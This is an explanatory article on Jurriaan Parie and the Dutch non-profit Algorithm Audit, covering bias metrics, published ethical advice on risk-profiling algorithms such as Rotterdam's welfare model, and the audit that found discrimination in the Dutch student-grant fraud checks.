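# Jurriaan Parie, Algorithm Audit and the testing of algorithms for bias

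## Who Jurriaan Parie is and what a bias test can show

Jurriaan Parie is a mathematician and data scientist who co-founded and directs Algorithm Audit, a non-profit organisation in The Hague. It tests algorithms for bias and publishes ethical advice on particular cases. Both activities are based on the claim that statistics can show when an algorithm treats two groups differently, but that people must judge whether the difference is acceptable.

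Parie left a career in corporate consulting to do this work, according to *Jurriaan Parie*, a profile from the European Institute of Public Administration (EIPA), which lists him as an outside expert. European AI Fund's *Interview with Jurriaan Parie, Samaa Mohammad and Ariën Voogt from Algorithm Audit* mentions an earlier job as an AI validator in industry, someone who checks models that a firm intends to rely on. His co-founder, Ariën Voogt, is a philosopher who was writing a doctorate in philosophy and theology at the time. The third board member interviewed, Samaa Mohammad, worked as a digital ethics specialist in industry.

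In *Onderzoek vooringenomenheid van zowel algoritme als ambtenaar*, an opinion piece published in the newspaper Het Parool in February 2024, Djwalapersad and Parie (2024) called for investigators to look for bias in civil servants as well as in algorithms. Their point matters here because an algorithm that scores people is usually one step in a procedure, and an official takes the next one.

### What the organisation does and who pays for it

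In September 2023, Voogt's slides for a Dutch internet-governance meeting, *Bottom-up algoritmes toetsen* (2023), described three lines of work at Algorithm Audit: commissions that advise on ethical questions in real algorithms, technical tools for finding and reducing bias, and a platform for sharing knowledge. The organisation's own profile, reproduced in Populer's *Algorithm Audit*, adds project work for public and private organisations. By early 2026, Algorithm Audit's home page, *Building public knowledge for responsible algorithms*, also listed the evaluation of large language models, a tool that helps organisations work out which risk category of the EU's AI Act applies to them, and membership of the Dutch and European standards bodies.

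Algorithm Audit also works outside government. SIDN's *Fair algorithms* describes a project for a car-sharing company that uses data on fast cornering and sudden braking to detect reckless drivers. Algorithm Audit was examining whether the company recognised patterns and intervened fairly. In the public sector, it helped the City of Amsterdam improve the documentation of its algorithms, and the Council of Europe chose it to provide two years of support to equality bodies, the public institutions that monitor equal treatment.

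Algorithm Audit's funders include the European AI & Society Fund and SIDN Fund, which is linked to the organisation that runs the .nl internet domain. Parie told SIDN that the fund had attached no restrictive conditions to its money, so Algorithm Audit could spend it on general costs such as an office in The Hague and financial advice, which the team needed because the bookkeeping had become too complex to do alone. The money also helped pay for experienced software developers.

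Algorithm Audit appears to be small and to rely on people with other commitments. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), which Parie co-wrote, acknowledges SIDN Fund money for six-month contracts for four of its seven authors. Floris Holstege led the quantitative work on the student-grant audit behind that paper while doing a doctorate (Holstege, *Policy work*). The version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 lists four authors, including Parie, at Algorithm Audit. The three board members admitted in their interview that public relations was lagging behind the core work.

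They also told the European AI Fund that they stay non-profit because standards for testing AI for bias should come out of collaboration with the people and groups affected, rather than be dictated by private auditors. According to its home page, the organisation puts public knowledge ahead of protecting its intellectual property, and publishes its reports and software. Non-profit status addresses the worry that an auditor might invent a norm and then sell compliance with it. It does less to address a more ordinary conflict of interest, since Algorithm Audit still takes on projects for organisations whose algorithms it examines, and a non-profit can want the next project too. Publication is probably the better safeguard, because outsiders can then check the work.

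### From a risk score to a legal question

Risk profiling means scoring or selecting people for a check based on characteristics that supposedly predict error or fraud. Tax offices and benefits agencies use it because they cannot investigate everyone and want to use their inspectors' time well. It need not involve machine learning. *Kaderwet toetsing algoritmen*, a bill by the Dutch members of parliament Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, defines risk profiling broadly enough to include any set of rules and instructions that automatically estimates the risk of someone breaking a norm, even a few lines of arithmetic.

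That breadth is deliberate. The AI Act does not cover systems that run only on rules written by people. The bill's explanatory memorandum (Six Dijkstra and Kathmann, *Memorie van toelichting*) reports that only 13 of 273 high-impact algorithms at 14 Dutch ministries count as high-risk AI systems under the Act.

The law forbids or restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, religion and disability. Which characteristics are protected depends on the setting. Six Dijkstra and Kathmann point out that age is a protected ground in the EU directive on employment but not in the directive on racial equality. "Race" is a legal umbrella term covering skin colour, ethnicity and national or ethnic origin.

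Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person worse because of the protected characteristic itself, as an agency would if it added points to a risk score for foreign descent. Few organisations now write such a rule down. The harder cases involve a proxy variable, a seemingly neutral characteristic that correlates with a protected one. Postcode is the standard example, because people of similar origin often live near one another. The memorandum describes how a combination of postcode area, income and household composition may disproportionately burden a protected group. Voogt's slides give a less obvious example of a possible proxy, the type of SIM card in a person's phone.

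Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Holstege and colleagues illustrate this with a pension case in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against a distinction based on part-time work. The rule did not mention sex, but it disadvantaged part-time workers. More than 80% of part-time workers in Spain in 2012 were women, so in practice the rule disadvantaged women.

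Under EU law, such a rule can be lawful despite the disadvantage it causes if the organisation shows that the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Few would dispute that stopping improper payments is a legitimate aim. The rule is appropriate if it actually serves that aim, and necessary if no less harmful method would serve it adequately. The organisation needs evidence for each part of this test, and judging necessity also requires weighing one kind of harm against another.

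### Choosing what to count

A bias test needs a bias metric, the quantity that the tester compares between groups. (Most of the technical literature says "fairness metric".) Holstege and colleagues write the general form as follows. An algorithm *f* takes a person's characteristics *x* and returns 1 for high risk or 0 otherwise. The true answer, *y*, is whether the person really was in breach. The metric assigns each person a number

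*m* = *M*(*f*(*x*), *y*),

and the tester compares the average of *m* inside a group with the average outside it.

Everything depends on what goes into *M*. If *m* is just the algorithm's output, its average is the share of the group labelled high risk. Demographic parity is the condition that this share is the same for each group:

P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | group A) = P(*f*(*x*) = 1 | group B).

If *m* also uses *y*, the metric can compare how often the algorithm is right, or what kind of mistake it makes.

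For their audit of the Dutch student-grant checks, Parie and his co-authors chose demographic parity, which compares the share of people labelled high risk in each group. Their legal reason was that indirect discrimination depends on a rule's adverse effect on a group, which this share measures directly. Their practical reason was that the agency knew the true answer for only 3,179 of 298,882 students, those whose cases its staff had reviewed by hand. Most fraud checks have some version of this problem, because an organisation learns the truth mainly about the people it investigates.

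To see how much the choice matters, suppose an agency uses a rule to select people for home visits and visits everyone the rule flags.

| Invented figures | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 300 (30%) | 100 (10%) |
| Flagged and in breach | 30 | 10 |
| Flagged and not in breach | 270 | 90 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 10% | 10% |

Demographic parity fails by 20 percentage points. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because with a thousand people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap wider than about three and a half points only one time in twenty. Yet a flag is equally reliable for both groups, since an inspector is as likely to find a breach when visiting someone in group A as in group B. The agency can use these figures to defend its rule as even-handed. The people in group A who were visited needlessly may disagree, since there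 are 270 of them, compared with 90 in group B.

Equality of opportunity, another reasonable metric, cannot be calculated here. It would compare the share of people in breach whom the rule caught in each group, but the table leaves out breaches among people nobody visited. If 40 people in each group were in breach, the rule caught 30 of 40 in group A and only 10 of 40 in group B. If the true numbers were 60 in group A and 20 in group B, it caught half in both. The table would be the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the agency would have to visit some people whom the rule had not flagged.

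Random visits would also help with the legal test. If they also found breaches 10% of the time, the rule would be no better than drawing lots, and the agency would struggle to call it appropriate. In both of the situations described above, the overall rate is 4%, so a visit based on a flag is two and a half times as likely to find a breach as a random one. The rule therefore helps find breaches, and the next question is whether it is necessary. Perhaps another rule, or a larger share of random visits, would find nearly as many breaches with a much smaller gap. A statistician can work out how many breaches each alternative would miss, but it is not a statistical question how many needless visits to group A a recovered euro justifies. Neither the 20-point gap nor the equal 10% rate settles whether the rule is lawful or fair.

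### Between words and numbers

Parie and his colleagues place their work in this gap, which the three board members described to the European AI Fund as lying between the qualitative requirements of law and ethics and the quantitative nature of AI. They said it remains unclear, for example, when an organisation may justifiably use a proxy for something like ethnicity and which metric it should use to measure fairness. In 2023, Voogt had asked which of 80 fairness metrics to pick and how large a discrepancy may be, and answered that no standard solution exists. The board members also said that certifying an algorithm as "ok" was impossible because nobody had established the criteria.

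Parie himself puts more weight on procedure. He told SIDN that fairness in an algorithm means not only excluding prejudice but also giving everyone with a stake a voice in the process and making clear who decides when to use the algorithm and who checks it. A rule could pass any metric in the example above without meeting these procedural requirements.

Researchers and standards-writers outside the organisation also see room for choice in the law. *From Risk Regulation to Risk Governance*, a study of Dutch policy on algorithmic profiling, finds that human rights law, data protection law and the AI Act all impose duties concerning discriminatory profiling but leave some freedom in how to carry them out. A voluntary Dutch technical agreement on profiling algorithms now fills in some of the detail. In *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), an article from the Dutch research institute TNO,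 the scientist Cor Veenman explains that the agreement cannot guarantee non-discrimination and that responsibility stays with the organisation using the algorithm.

Measuring bias can give each side of a dispute more numbers to argue with. The invented agency could cite the 10%, and its critics could cite the 20 points. That still seems better than having no table, because then nobody in group A would know there was anything to argue about. Algorithm Audit raised the concern itself when it organised a panel for a data-protection conference. The panel description, in CPDP's *Empirical methods for fairer AI*, includes the question of whether bias testing inevitably leads to a feared "battle of numbers".

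Another risk is that lawmakers will expect statistics to settle whether an algorithm discriminates. The Dutch bill would require both qualitative and quantitative tests of government risk-profiling algorithms, and Six Dijkstra and Kathmann credit Algorithm Audit with advice and support on its text. In their memorandum, they promise a standard method for establishing scientifically whether an algorithm discriminates. Taken literally, that is more than Algorithm Audit claims for its own software. In the description it supplied for OECD's *Unsupervised bias detection tool*, it warns that a quantitative discrepancy does not by itself establish discrimination, and that people have to interpret the results to decide which disparities are unfair. The bill's design is more careful than the memorandum's promise, since it combines the statistics with a qualitative test and a weighing of proportionality.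 Algorithm Audit proposes that a panel do this weighing, one real algorithm at a time, and that the resulting advice be published under the name "algoprudence".

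## Ethical advice case by case: how the commissions work and what they decided

Algoprudence is Algorithm Audit's word for published, non-binding ethical advice on particular algorithms. It is modelled on jurisprudence, the court decisions that lawyers consult when a statute leaves a question open. Meuwese, Parie and Voogt (2024), in *Hoe 'algoprudentie' kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes*, define it more broadly as concrete, case-based and decentralised judgement about the responsible use of algorithms. The three are not independent of Algorithm Audit, and they disclose this. Parie and Voogt run the organisation, and Anne Meuwese, a professor of public law at Leiden University, sits on its advisory board.

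### Why judge cases instead of certifying algorithms

The board members told the European AI Fund that there are no agreed criteria for certifying algorithms, and that such criteria would have to cover discrimination law, data-processing law and technical quality. A commission can still judge a case without them, because it can reject one variable for one good reason and leave the rest open, while a certifier has to be satisfied on every count. The commission also knows what the algorithm is for, whom it affects and what the alternatives are.

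Dutch administrative law requires public bodies to give reasons for their decisions, prepare them with care and act without bias. These principles apply to risk profiling, but Meuwese and colleagues find them too abstract to settle the choices a developer faces. The duty of care requires a suitable method of weighing facts and interests, but does not specify whether machine learning is suitable or which of 60 available characteristics a city should feed into a model. The ban on bias is hard to apply because every characteristic correlates to some extent with a protected one, so proxies differ only in degree and there is no clear cut-off.

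In their view, no public institution was filling this gap. Courts can rule only on disputes brought to them, and few disputes about algorithms reach court. Legislators should not write rules at that level of detail. The supervisory authority had said it would explain the norms, but had done little of this by March 2024. Existing human-rights assessments help an organisation map an algorithm's effects, but the organisation must still make the final judgement itself.

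The board members want others to learn from the published advice, challenge it and reuse it. Meuwese and colleagues imagine people annotating it the way lawyers annotate court judgments. They also insist on the "prudence" in the name, because a list of best practices would record what people do without any argument about whether it is right.

### From a case to published advice

Anyone can submit a case, and Algorithm Audit also asks AI experts for suggestions. The city of Rotterdam did not commission the work on its welfare algorithm. Algorithm Audit took up the case because the algorithm was controversial, the issue mattered to many municipalities, and journalists had used freedom-of-information requests to obtain unusually detailed documentation.

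Algorithm Audit first consulted experts and citizens with experience of welfare checks, and wrote a problem statement setting out the background and the ethical questions. A normative advice commission, a group of experts and stakeholders convened for the case, then met in Rotterdam on 30 June 2023. Algorithm Audit drafted the advice from that discussion, and all the members approved the text on 30 August. One member, Francien Dechesne, works at Leiden University, whose *Algoprudence* reports that the minister for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, received the advice on 29 November.

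The case has a code, AA:2023:02, so that people can cite it like a court judgment. The letters stand for Algorithm Audit, and the numbers for the year and the case.

*Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) is a collective text. Its statements need not match any one commission member's view, and no member answers for it individually. That probably makes it easier for a serving politician or ombudsman to take part. It also hides disagreement that a dissenting opinion would show in a court, and that would be useful to anyone wanting to challenge the advice.

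### The Rotterdam welfare algorithm

Dutch municipalities periodically re-examine people on welfare to see whether they still qualify. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose whom to call in. The model scored each recipient's risk of receiving benefits unlawfully, and the city selected people with high scores. Meuwese and colleagues describe a model trained on more than 60 characteristics. Journalists writing for the Rainforest Journalism Fund counted 315 variables. The figures may differ because one characteristic can produce several variables.

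Race, ethnicity and place of birth were not among the 315 variables, but some of those included could act as proxies for ethnicity in a city where more than half the residents are first- or second-generation migrants. Rotterdam's court of audit had warned about one of them, low literacy, in 2021. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said the city then tried to remove some proxies but others remained. Journalists from VPRO Argos and Lighthouse Reports also criticised the use of officials' subjective impressions and found that the training data were unrepresentative. According to Meuwese and colleagues, the problem with the data concerned young people.

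Five people sat on the commission:

- Abderrahman El Aazani, a researcher at the Rotterdam-Rijnmond ombudsman's office
- Francien Dechesne, associate professor of law and digital technologies at Leiden University
- Maarten van Asten, the alderman responsible for finance and digitalisation in the city of Tilburg
- Munish Ramlal, ombudsman for the Amsterdam metropolitan area
- Oskar Gstrein, assistant professor of governance and innovation at the University of Groningen

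The commission concluded that a municipality may use algorithmic profiling to select people for re-examination, provided that it can explain each selection, justifies every variable and does not rely on profiling alone. Rotterdam's model did not meet these conditions.

#### An explanation that a citizen can use

Rotterdam had used xgboost, a method that scores people by combining hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each of which sorts them through a series of yes-or-no questions. The commission considered what the city could truthfully write to someone it had selected. The city could report that a certain share of the trees had picked the person out by age and another share by living arrangement. Nobody could contest that in practice, because an objection would have to address the whole set of trees. An acceptable letter would state that the person was selected for being between two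 given ages and living in a given type of household.

The commission therefore advised municipalities to use simpler methods, such as logistic regression, which gives each characteristic a single weight. A city could use such a method to choose the variables and cut-off points, then write the profile as a short list of categories. The commission also advised naming the criteria in selection letters. It added that an xgboost explanation might also breach data-protection and administrative law, though no court had yet ruled on this.

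Lighthouse Reports had made a similar complaint, that people the model singled out could not get a meaningful explanation. The commission's test works well for contestability, since a person can check an age band and dispute a household type. It is weaker as a test of fairness, because "you live in this postcode" is just as easy to explain. The requirement may also reduce accuracy. Rotterdam had picked xgboost over a handful of alternatives because it performed best in tests, and the advice does not estimate how many errors a simpler profile would miss.

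The commission also wanted stricter requirements for variables chosen by an algorithm than for those chosen by experts. This is harder to defend, because the two methods differ less than they seem to. By the commission's own account, hand-made profiles can discriminate too, and experts often justify them with statistics.

#### Random samples

The commission advised municipalities to keep drawing random samples alongside their profiles and to change the profiles from time to time, because profiling can create a feedback loop. Officials who check one group more often will find more errors in it, even if people in other groups make just as many. If those findings then become training data, the group's scores rise and officials check it even more often. Random samples also include people no profile would select, so municipalities can keep checking their profiles for bias.

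#### Seventeen variables

The commission then went through 17 variables from the Rotterdam case.

| Advice | Variables |
|---|---|
| Usable (6) | Age; missing an appointment with the municipality; reminders to supply information; taking part in a back-to-work programme; type of household; the cost-sharing rule, which lowers the benefit of people who live with other adults |
| Not usable (11) | Postcode or neighbourhood; sex or gender; low literacy; ADHD; seeing a psychologist; number of children; sector of work experience; reason for an appointment; type of contact, such as phone or e-mail; assertiveness; professional appearance |

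Missing an appointment without notice is the easiest criterion to defend, because the commission saw it as a sign that someone was not cooperating, and so as reasonably connected to the purpose of the check. The commission rejected postcode and low literacy because they are proxies for origin. "Assertiveness" was an official's impression of a person, and no scoring protocol could make it objective. More generally, the commission worried that one clash with an official could count against someone for years. Work experience is a poor guide because the job market changes and last year's pattern may not hold.

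The commission did not settle for the simple rule of excluding every characteristic a person cannot change. That rule would exclude age, although municipalities have good reason to exempt people above pension age from re-examination. It would also allow postcode, since people can in principle move, even if many welfare recipients have little choice about where they live.

Still, age is an awkward variable to approve in this case because the training data did not represent young people well, so a model that uses age could treat them unfairly. The commission required reliable historical data but otherwise left data quality aside because existing guidelines already covered it. A city that copied the list but did not follow the guidelines would miss the problem.

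Household type raises a similar doubt. If every characteristic correlates with a protected one to some degree, so does household type, and the advice gives no correlation figures to explain why household type is acceptable but the number of children is not. The commission called the list a suggestion and told organisations to keep weighing each variable in their own context.

#### Help or suspicion

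In all these verdicts, the commission assumed that a re-examination is a strict check. Officially, a fraud investigation is a separate procedure that requires concrete indications of fraud, but people invited to a re-examination can find the invitation stressful and take it as an accusation. The commission would allow more if the purpose were to help people get their paperwork right.

Low literacy is the clearest example. People who struggle to read are more likely to make mistakes on a complicated form. A municipality that selects them to offer help uses this connection for their benefit, but one that selects them for a strict check burdens a group in which people of certain origins are overrepresented. The commission also saw more room for such variables in internal research into why some groups find applications difficult.

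The commission anticipated that a city might simply rename its checks, so it asked for changes in practice. It said officials should treat a mistake first as a failure of the system, offer alternatives to digital forms and receive training in a service-minded approach. It also suggested a small payment to people who cooperate. It is unclear what should happen when an official who is there to help discovers that someone has received too much money. If the city demands it back, the person may well experience the visit as a check.

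### SIM cards and disinformation

The board members also told the European AI Fund about published advice on risk-profiling methods that ruled out SIM card type and postcode because both serve as proxies for ethnicity. SIM card type is the more useful precedent, because a developer might not suspect that it is a proxy.

Another commission examined software for detecting disinformation on Twitter. OECD's *Higher-dimensional bias in a BERT-based disinformation classifier* (2024) describes the case. BERT is a language model that developers can adapt to sort texts into categories. Algorithm Audit's team had trained the classifier on a public research dataset, so the case was a demonstration, whereas the Rotterdam commission judged a system that a city had used on its residents. The project's software page on PyPI, *An expert-led, deliberative audit informed by a quantitative bias scan*, lists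 Parie as a consultant at Deloitte.

The team ran its bias detection tool, which searches for groups with unusually high error rates without using data on ethnicity or other protected characteristics. In one group, whose members tended to have verified profiles and many followers, the classifier wrongly labelled true content as false 8 percentage points more often. In another group, with fewer followers and mostly unverified profiles, it labelled false content as true 13 percentage points more often. The second group had only 46 items, so the gap amounts to about six errors at most. The team repeated the analysis with 162 different settings and reports the same pattern.

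Four academics and two civil-society organisations then considered whether these differences were acceptable. They found no direct link to a protected characteristic, but noted that a verified profile or a large following could be a proxy for socio-economic status. A majority thought it worse to label true content as false than to miss false content, since a wrong label is unfair to the author and restricts free expression. But where human moderators review what the software flags, they advised focusing on the false content it misses. The two positions are consistent, because a moderator can correct a wrong flag but never sees a post the software let through.

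The commission judged the differences justifiable under certain conditions, including limits on error rates, clear explanations and an accessible way to appeal. Members were less troubled by strict treatment of widely followed users than by lenient treatment, because these users can spread disinformation further. They made an exception for groups such as journalists, who could suffer unjustly.

The commission concluded that the risk of proxy discrimination was low. In the European AI Fund interview, this became a belief that no such hidden indirect bias occurs, which is a stronger claim. The project page also lists more than 20 endorsements. Some come from people with other links to the organisation, including Meuwese, Samaa Mohammad and Floris Holstege, so the endorsements are weaker support than their number suggests.

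At the time of the interview, Algorithm Audit was also reviewing how to test the fairness of a computer-vision algorithm that blurs parts of images.

### Who judges, and who asks the question

Algorithm Audit selects the cases, convenes the commissions, writes the problem statements and drafts the advice, so it could steer the result without pressuring anyone. In the Rotterdam case, the main question was which characteristics are suitable for risk profiles, which presupposes that profiles will be used. The subtitle of Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls risk profiling a smokescreen for structural discrimination and inequality. A commission that spends its meeting deciding which variables are suitable is unlikely to reach that conclusion.

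The members themselves raised explainability and the treatment of citizens, which became two of the main parts of the advice. This is some evidence that they did more than fill in a form. Algorithm Audit describes both itself and the commission as fully independent. Its funders at the time included the Dutch interior ministry.

The larger gap is that the Rotterdam list names nobody as a welfare recipient. The board members told the European AI Fund that commissions include people subjected to the algorithm, and Voogt had promised in his 2023 slides to include affected groups. Two members came from ombudsman's offices, which deal with citizens' complaints. Algorithm Audit had also consulted citizens beforehand, which let them describe their experience but did not give them the say in the verdict that commission members had. The members included a city alderman, whose colleagues elsewhere might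 want to use such a profile.

Meuwese and colleagues leave open who may judge. One option is to let anyone contribute but give some bodies more weight. Another is to recognise certain bodies in advance, such as ethics committees and supervisory authorities. They do not think that algoprudence should depend on Algorithm Audit alone or that every judgement must follow its procedure, and they accept that support for any verdict will depend on how carefully it was reached. This is a fair answer about the future, but Algorithm Audit organised all the cases described here.

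### Does a verdict travel?

Algoprudence is worth the effort only if advice on one algorithm helps with the next. Meuwese and colleagues say that the Rotterdam verdict is specific to its context but extends to similar contexts, citing Amsterdam's Smart Check as an example. Amsterdam tested this model on new welfare applications to pick out those that deserved a closer look. The model scores each characteristic separately and adds up the scores.

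Some of the Rotterdam advice, such as the call for random samples, applies easily to Amsterdam's Smart Check, but the verdict on xgboost does not. Amsterdam, unlike Rotterdam, could tell an applicant how much each characteristic had contributed. Yet how the model arrives at each of those scores is still opaque, and Meuwese and colleagues doubt that an applicant could understand much of the explanation. Amsterdam also wanted to get decisions right at the start rather than check people afterwards, which is closer to the helpful approach that would justify more freedom. A second commission could reasonably cite the Rotterdam advice either to approve the Smart Check or to reject it. Algoprudence has no hierarchy by design, so it lacks the appeals that courts use to settle such disputes.

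The precedent still has some use, because an Amsterdam official who had read the Rotterdam advice would know which questions to answer and would need a reason to depart from it.

### Has anyone followed the advice?

Because the advice is not binding, its effect depends on how others use it. Meuwese and colleagues expect professionals to need good reasons for ignoring a known consensus, especially if the law makes them document their choices. Judges may be less forgiving of a public body that overlooked available advice, and politicians can use the advice to question officials. Meuwese and colleagues think that putting the norms into binding law, for instance by banning xgboost, would be too rigid, since the technique may be justified elsewhere or become easier to explain.

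These routes are plausible, but there is little evidence that anyone has taken them. According to the Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients*, Rotterdam stopped using its model at the beginning of 2022. That was well before the commission met, so Rotterdam cannot count as a success. Amsterdam decided in early 2024 not to adopt the Smart Check, after evaluating its own pilot. Meuwese and colleagues say other municipalities are already learning from the Rotterdam advice, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal and name no municipality.

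In an answer to parliamentary questions, the Dutch government wrote that the norms for automated risk selection were not yet settled (Tweede Kamer, 2025). This supports the claim that there is a gap to fill, but also suggests that algoprudence had still not filled it more than a year after the minister received the Rotterdam advice.

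## Testing for bias with and without data on ethnicity: the Dutch student-grant checks

Correlation figures of the kind missing from the Rotterdam advice exist for the Dutch student-grant checks, because the national statistics office supplied data on students' origins. Parie and his co-authors later searched the same records for bias without the origin data, then compared the results.

DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the agency that pays Dutch student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. It uses the CUB process to check whether they do. From 2012 to June 2023, an algorithm scored every recipient of the higher grant, DUO staff used the scores to choose whom to investigate, and outside inspectors visited the students' homes.

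### The scoring rule

The algorithm was a short formula, which Holstege and colleagues set out in full:

score = R1 × (R2 + R3).

R1 is a multiplier for the type of education. R2 is a number of points based on the student's age and the distance to the parents' address, generally higher for younger students and those living closer. R3 adds up to 30 points for certain mismatches between a student's current age and the ages in DUO's and the municipality's records. DUO treated a score of 60 or more as high risk. If the distance was unknown, the score was 0 and the student went into a separate "unknown" category.

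For example, a student aged 21 or 22 who lives 5 to 10 kilometres from home and has an R3 of 0 has an R2 of 55. The rest depends on the type of education.

| Type of education | R1 | Score | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest vocational track (MBO 1–2) | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Upper vocational track (MBO 3–4) | 1.1 | 61 (rounded) | High |
| Higher professional education (HBO) | 1.0 | 55 | Medium |
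| University (WO) | 0.8 | 44 | Medium |

According to Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection*, DUO had estimated that students in lower tracks live away from home less often. Even if that is true of students in general, it may reveal little about those who claim the higher grant.

DUO had also checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, which made it possible to test the rule. In the Ministerie van OCW's letter to parliament, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, the education minister reported that age and education type predicted misuse too poorly to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and only among HBO and university students. Under the legal test of indirect discrimination, a criterion that does not predict misuse is hard to defend as an appropriate way of finding it.

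### What the data on origin showed

DUO commissioned Algorithm Audit to examine the process, and Algorithm Audit published the results on origin in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). The test was a form of supervised bias detection, which uses data on the demographic groups of interest. Statistics Netherlands provided group totals covering more than 300,000 students across five years. Students were counted as having a "non-European migration background" if they or at least one parent were born outside Europe.

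| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Labelled high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Received a home visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| DUO concluded there was misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk label, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. These figures cover everyone who received the grant on the reference date, so they have no sampling error.

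Education and distance produced the gap in the risk labels. In the lowest vocational track, 63.3% of students had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. The share was also much higher among students living within a kilometre of their parents than among those living over 50 kilometres away. Age reduced the gap but did not close it, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the rule gave older students fewer points.

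The 2019 figures show that a single metric can mislead. Across all recipients, students with a non-European background were labelled high risk at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin. Many had parents whose address was unknown, often because they were refugees or other immigrants, so the formula gave them a score of 0. Among students whose distance from their parents' address was known, Algorithm Audit's counts imply that 48% of those with a non-European background were high risk, compared with 34% of the others. Staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select students with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin.

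#### The part played by staff

DUO employees worked down regional lists in order of score and decided whom to investigate. They considered, for example, whether the student lived with relatives and how many people shared the space. Their instructions excluded student housing and care institutions. Among students the algorithm had labelled high risk in 2014, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. In the low-risk group, they were 1.8 times as likely.

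The published counts allow a rough estimate of how much each step contributed. If staff had selected the same number of students from each broad risk group (high, low and unknown) without any further skew, about 32% of those selected would have had a non-European background. The actual share was about 63%, and the starting point was 22%. By this measure, the algorithm accounts for about 10 points of the increase and the manual step for about 31. But staff started with the highest scores, and the share in the "very high" category was 43.5%, so some of the 31 points are also due to the algorithm.

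This supports Djwalapersad and Parie's call in Het Parool three months earlier to examine officials too. An audit of the formula alone would have missed most of the disparity. But a biased outcome at the manual stage does not show that the employees were prejudiced. Algorithm Audit found no indication of prejudice in individual officials and pointed out that the instructions could have caused the skew, for example by excluding student housing. It did not investigate which explanation was right.

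#### Did the visits find more misuse?

The rate of findings per visit is awkward for critics of DUO. The counts imply that in 2014 about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background ended in a finding of misuse, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. In 2019 the rates were closer, at roughly 51% and 32%. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mostly to excessive checking. Although extra checks lead to more findings, they do not explain why a larger share of visits ended in one.

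The higher rate also does not show that these students cheated more often. Staff had picked them by different routes, and the findings of misuse were DUO's own. After a change in the law, DUO only had to show it was plausible that a student did not live at the registered address. Amnesty interviewed Mohammed, a former student who had studied while doing an internship and working as a taxi driver. Inspectors never met him, and DUO withdrew his grant after three neighbours said they had never seen "a student" at the address. Algorithm Audit could not test the visits for bias, and the random samples were too small to compare misuse between groups.

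### From the first reports to repayment

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students represented by a group of lawyers against DUO had a migration background. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, suspended the algorithm and ordered random checks instead (Erasmus Magazine, *Dijkgraaf acts to temporarily disable DUO algorithm*).

The consultancy PwC then investigated for the ministry, using data on migration background by postcode area. It concluded that the process had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, and that staff had contributed by doing more checks in areas with many immigrants (DutchNews' *Student finance group Duo did discriminate in fraud probes* (2024)). The government published the PwC report and apologised on 1 March 2024, before Algorithm Audit had any data on students' origins.

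Those data arrived on 6 May, and Dijkgraaf sent Algorithm Audit's analysis to parliament on 22 May. His accompanying letter, Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), said that the distortion seemed even stronger than PwC's work had suggested. He also told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, that he recognised the finding about manual selection from PwC's report. The May letter offered no compensation.

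Compensation followed in November 2024, under a new minister. On 29 October a court in Overijssel had ruled that DUO could not use evidence from a home visit because the selection had been indirectly discriminatory. The minister expected other courts to agree and decided to reverse all fines and repayment demands from the risk-based checks, for an estimated 10,000 students. He acknowledged that some people who had deliberately misused the grant would also get money back. Holstege and colleagues put the compensation plan at €61 million.

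That month, the Dutch data protection authority found that the criteria had no objective justification and that DUO's use of the algorithm was discriminatory and unlawful, Computable reported.

Amnesty International welcomed the repayments but thought the government had acknowledged too little. The formula gave students more points for being in vocational education, which Amnesty considers discrimination based on socio-economic status, whatever the students' origin. Dutch equal-treatment law does not list socio-economic status as a protected ground, and Amnesty wants it added. It also criticised the investigations, including the data protection authority's, for not fully testing each criterion against human rights law. Algorithm Audit's figures do have this limit. They measure unequal treatment by origin, and others must judge whether it is legally justified. Amnesty wants governments to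 prohibit risk profiling unless they can guarantee that it does not discriminate.

In late 2024, the ministry still planned to develop a new system of checks. In June 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in public services altogether and cited DUO as an example (Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026)).

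### Why ethnicity data are often missing

An organisation that wants to run a supervised test usually does not know its clients' ethnicity. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of special categories of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on that list, so testing for bias by age or sex is easier.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. Holstege and colleagues think it is still unclear how this exception fits with the GDPR. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems. It may still be of little use for DUO's formula, which is purely rule-based and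 so probably falls outside the Act.

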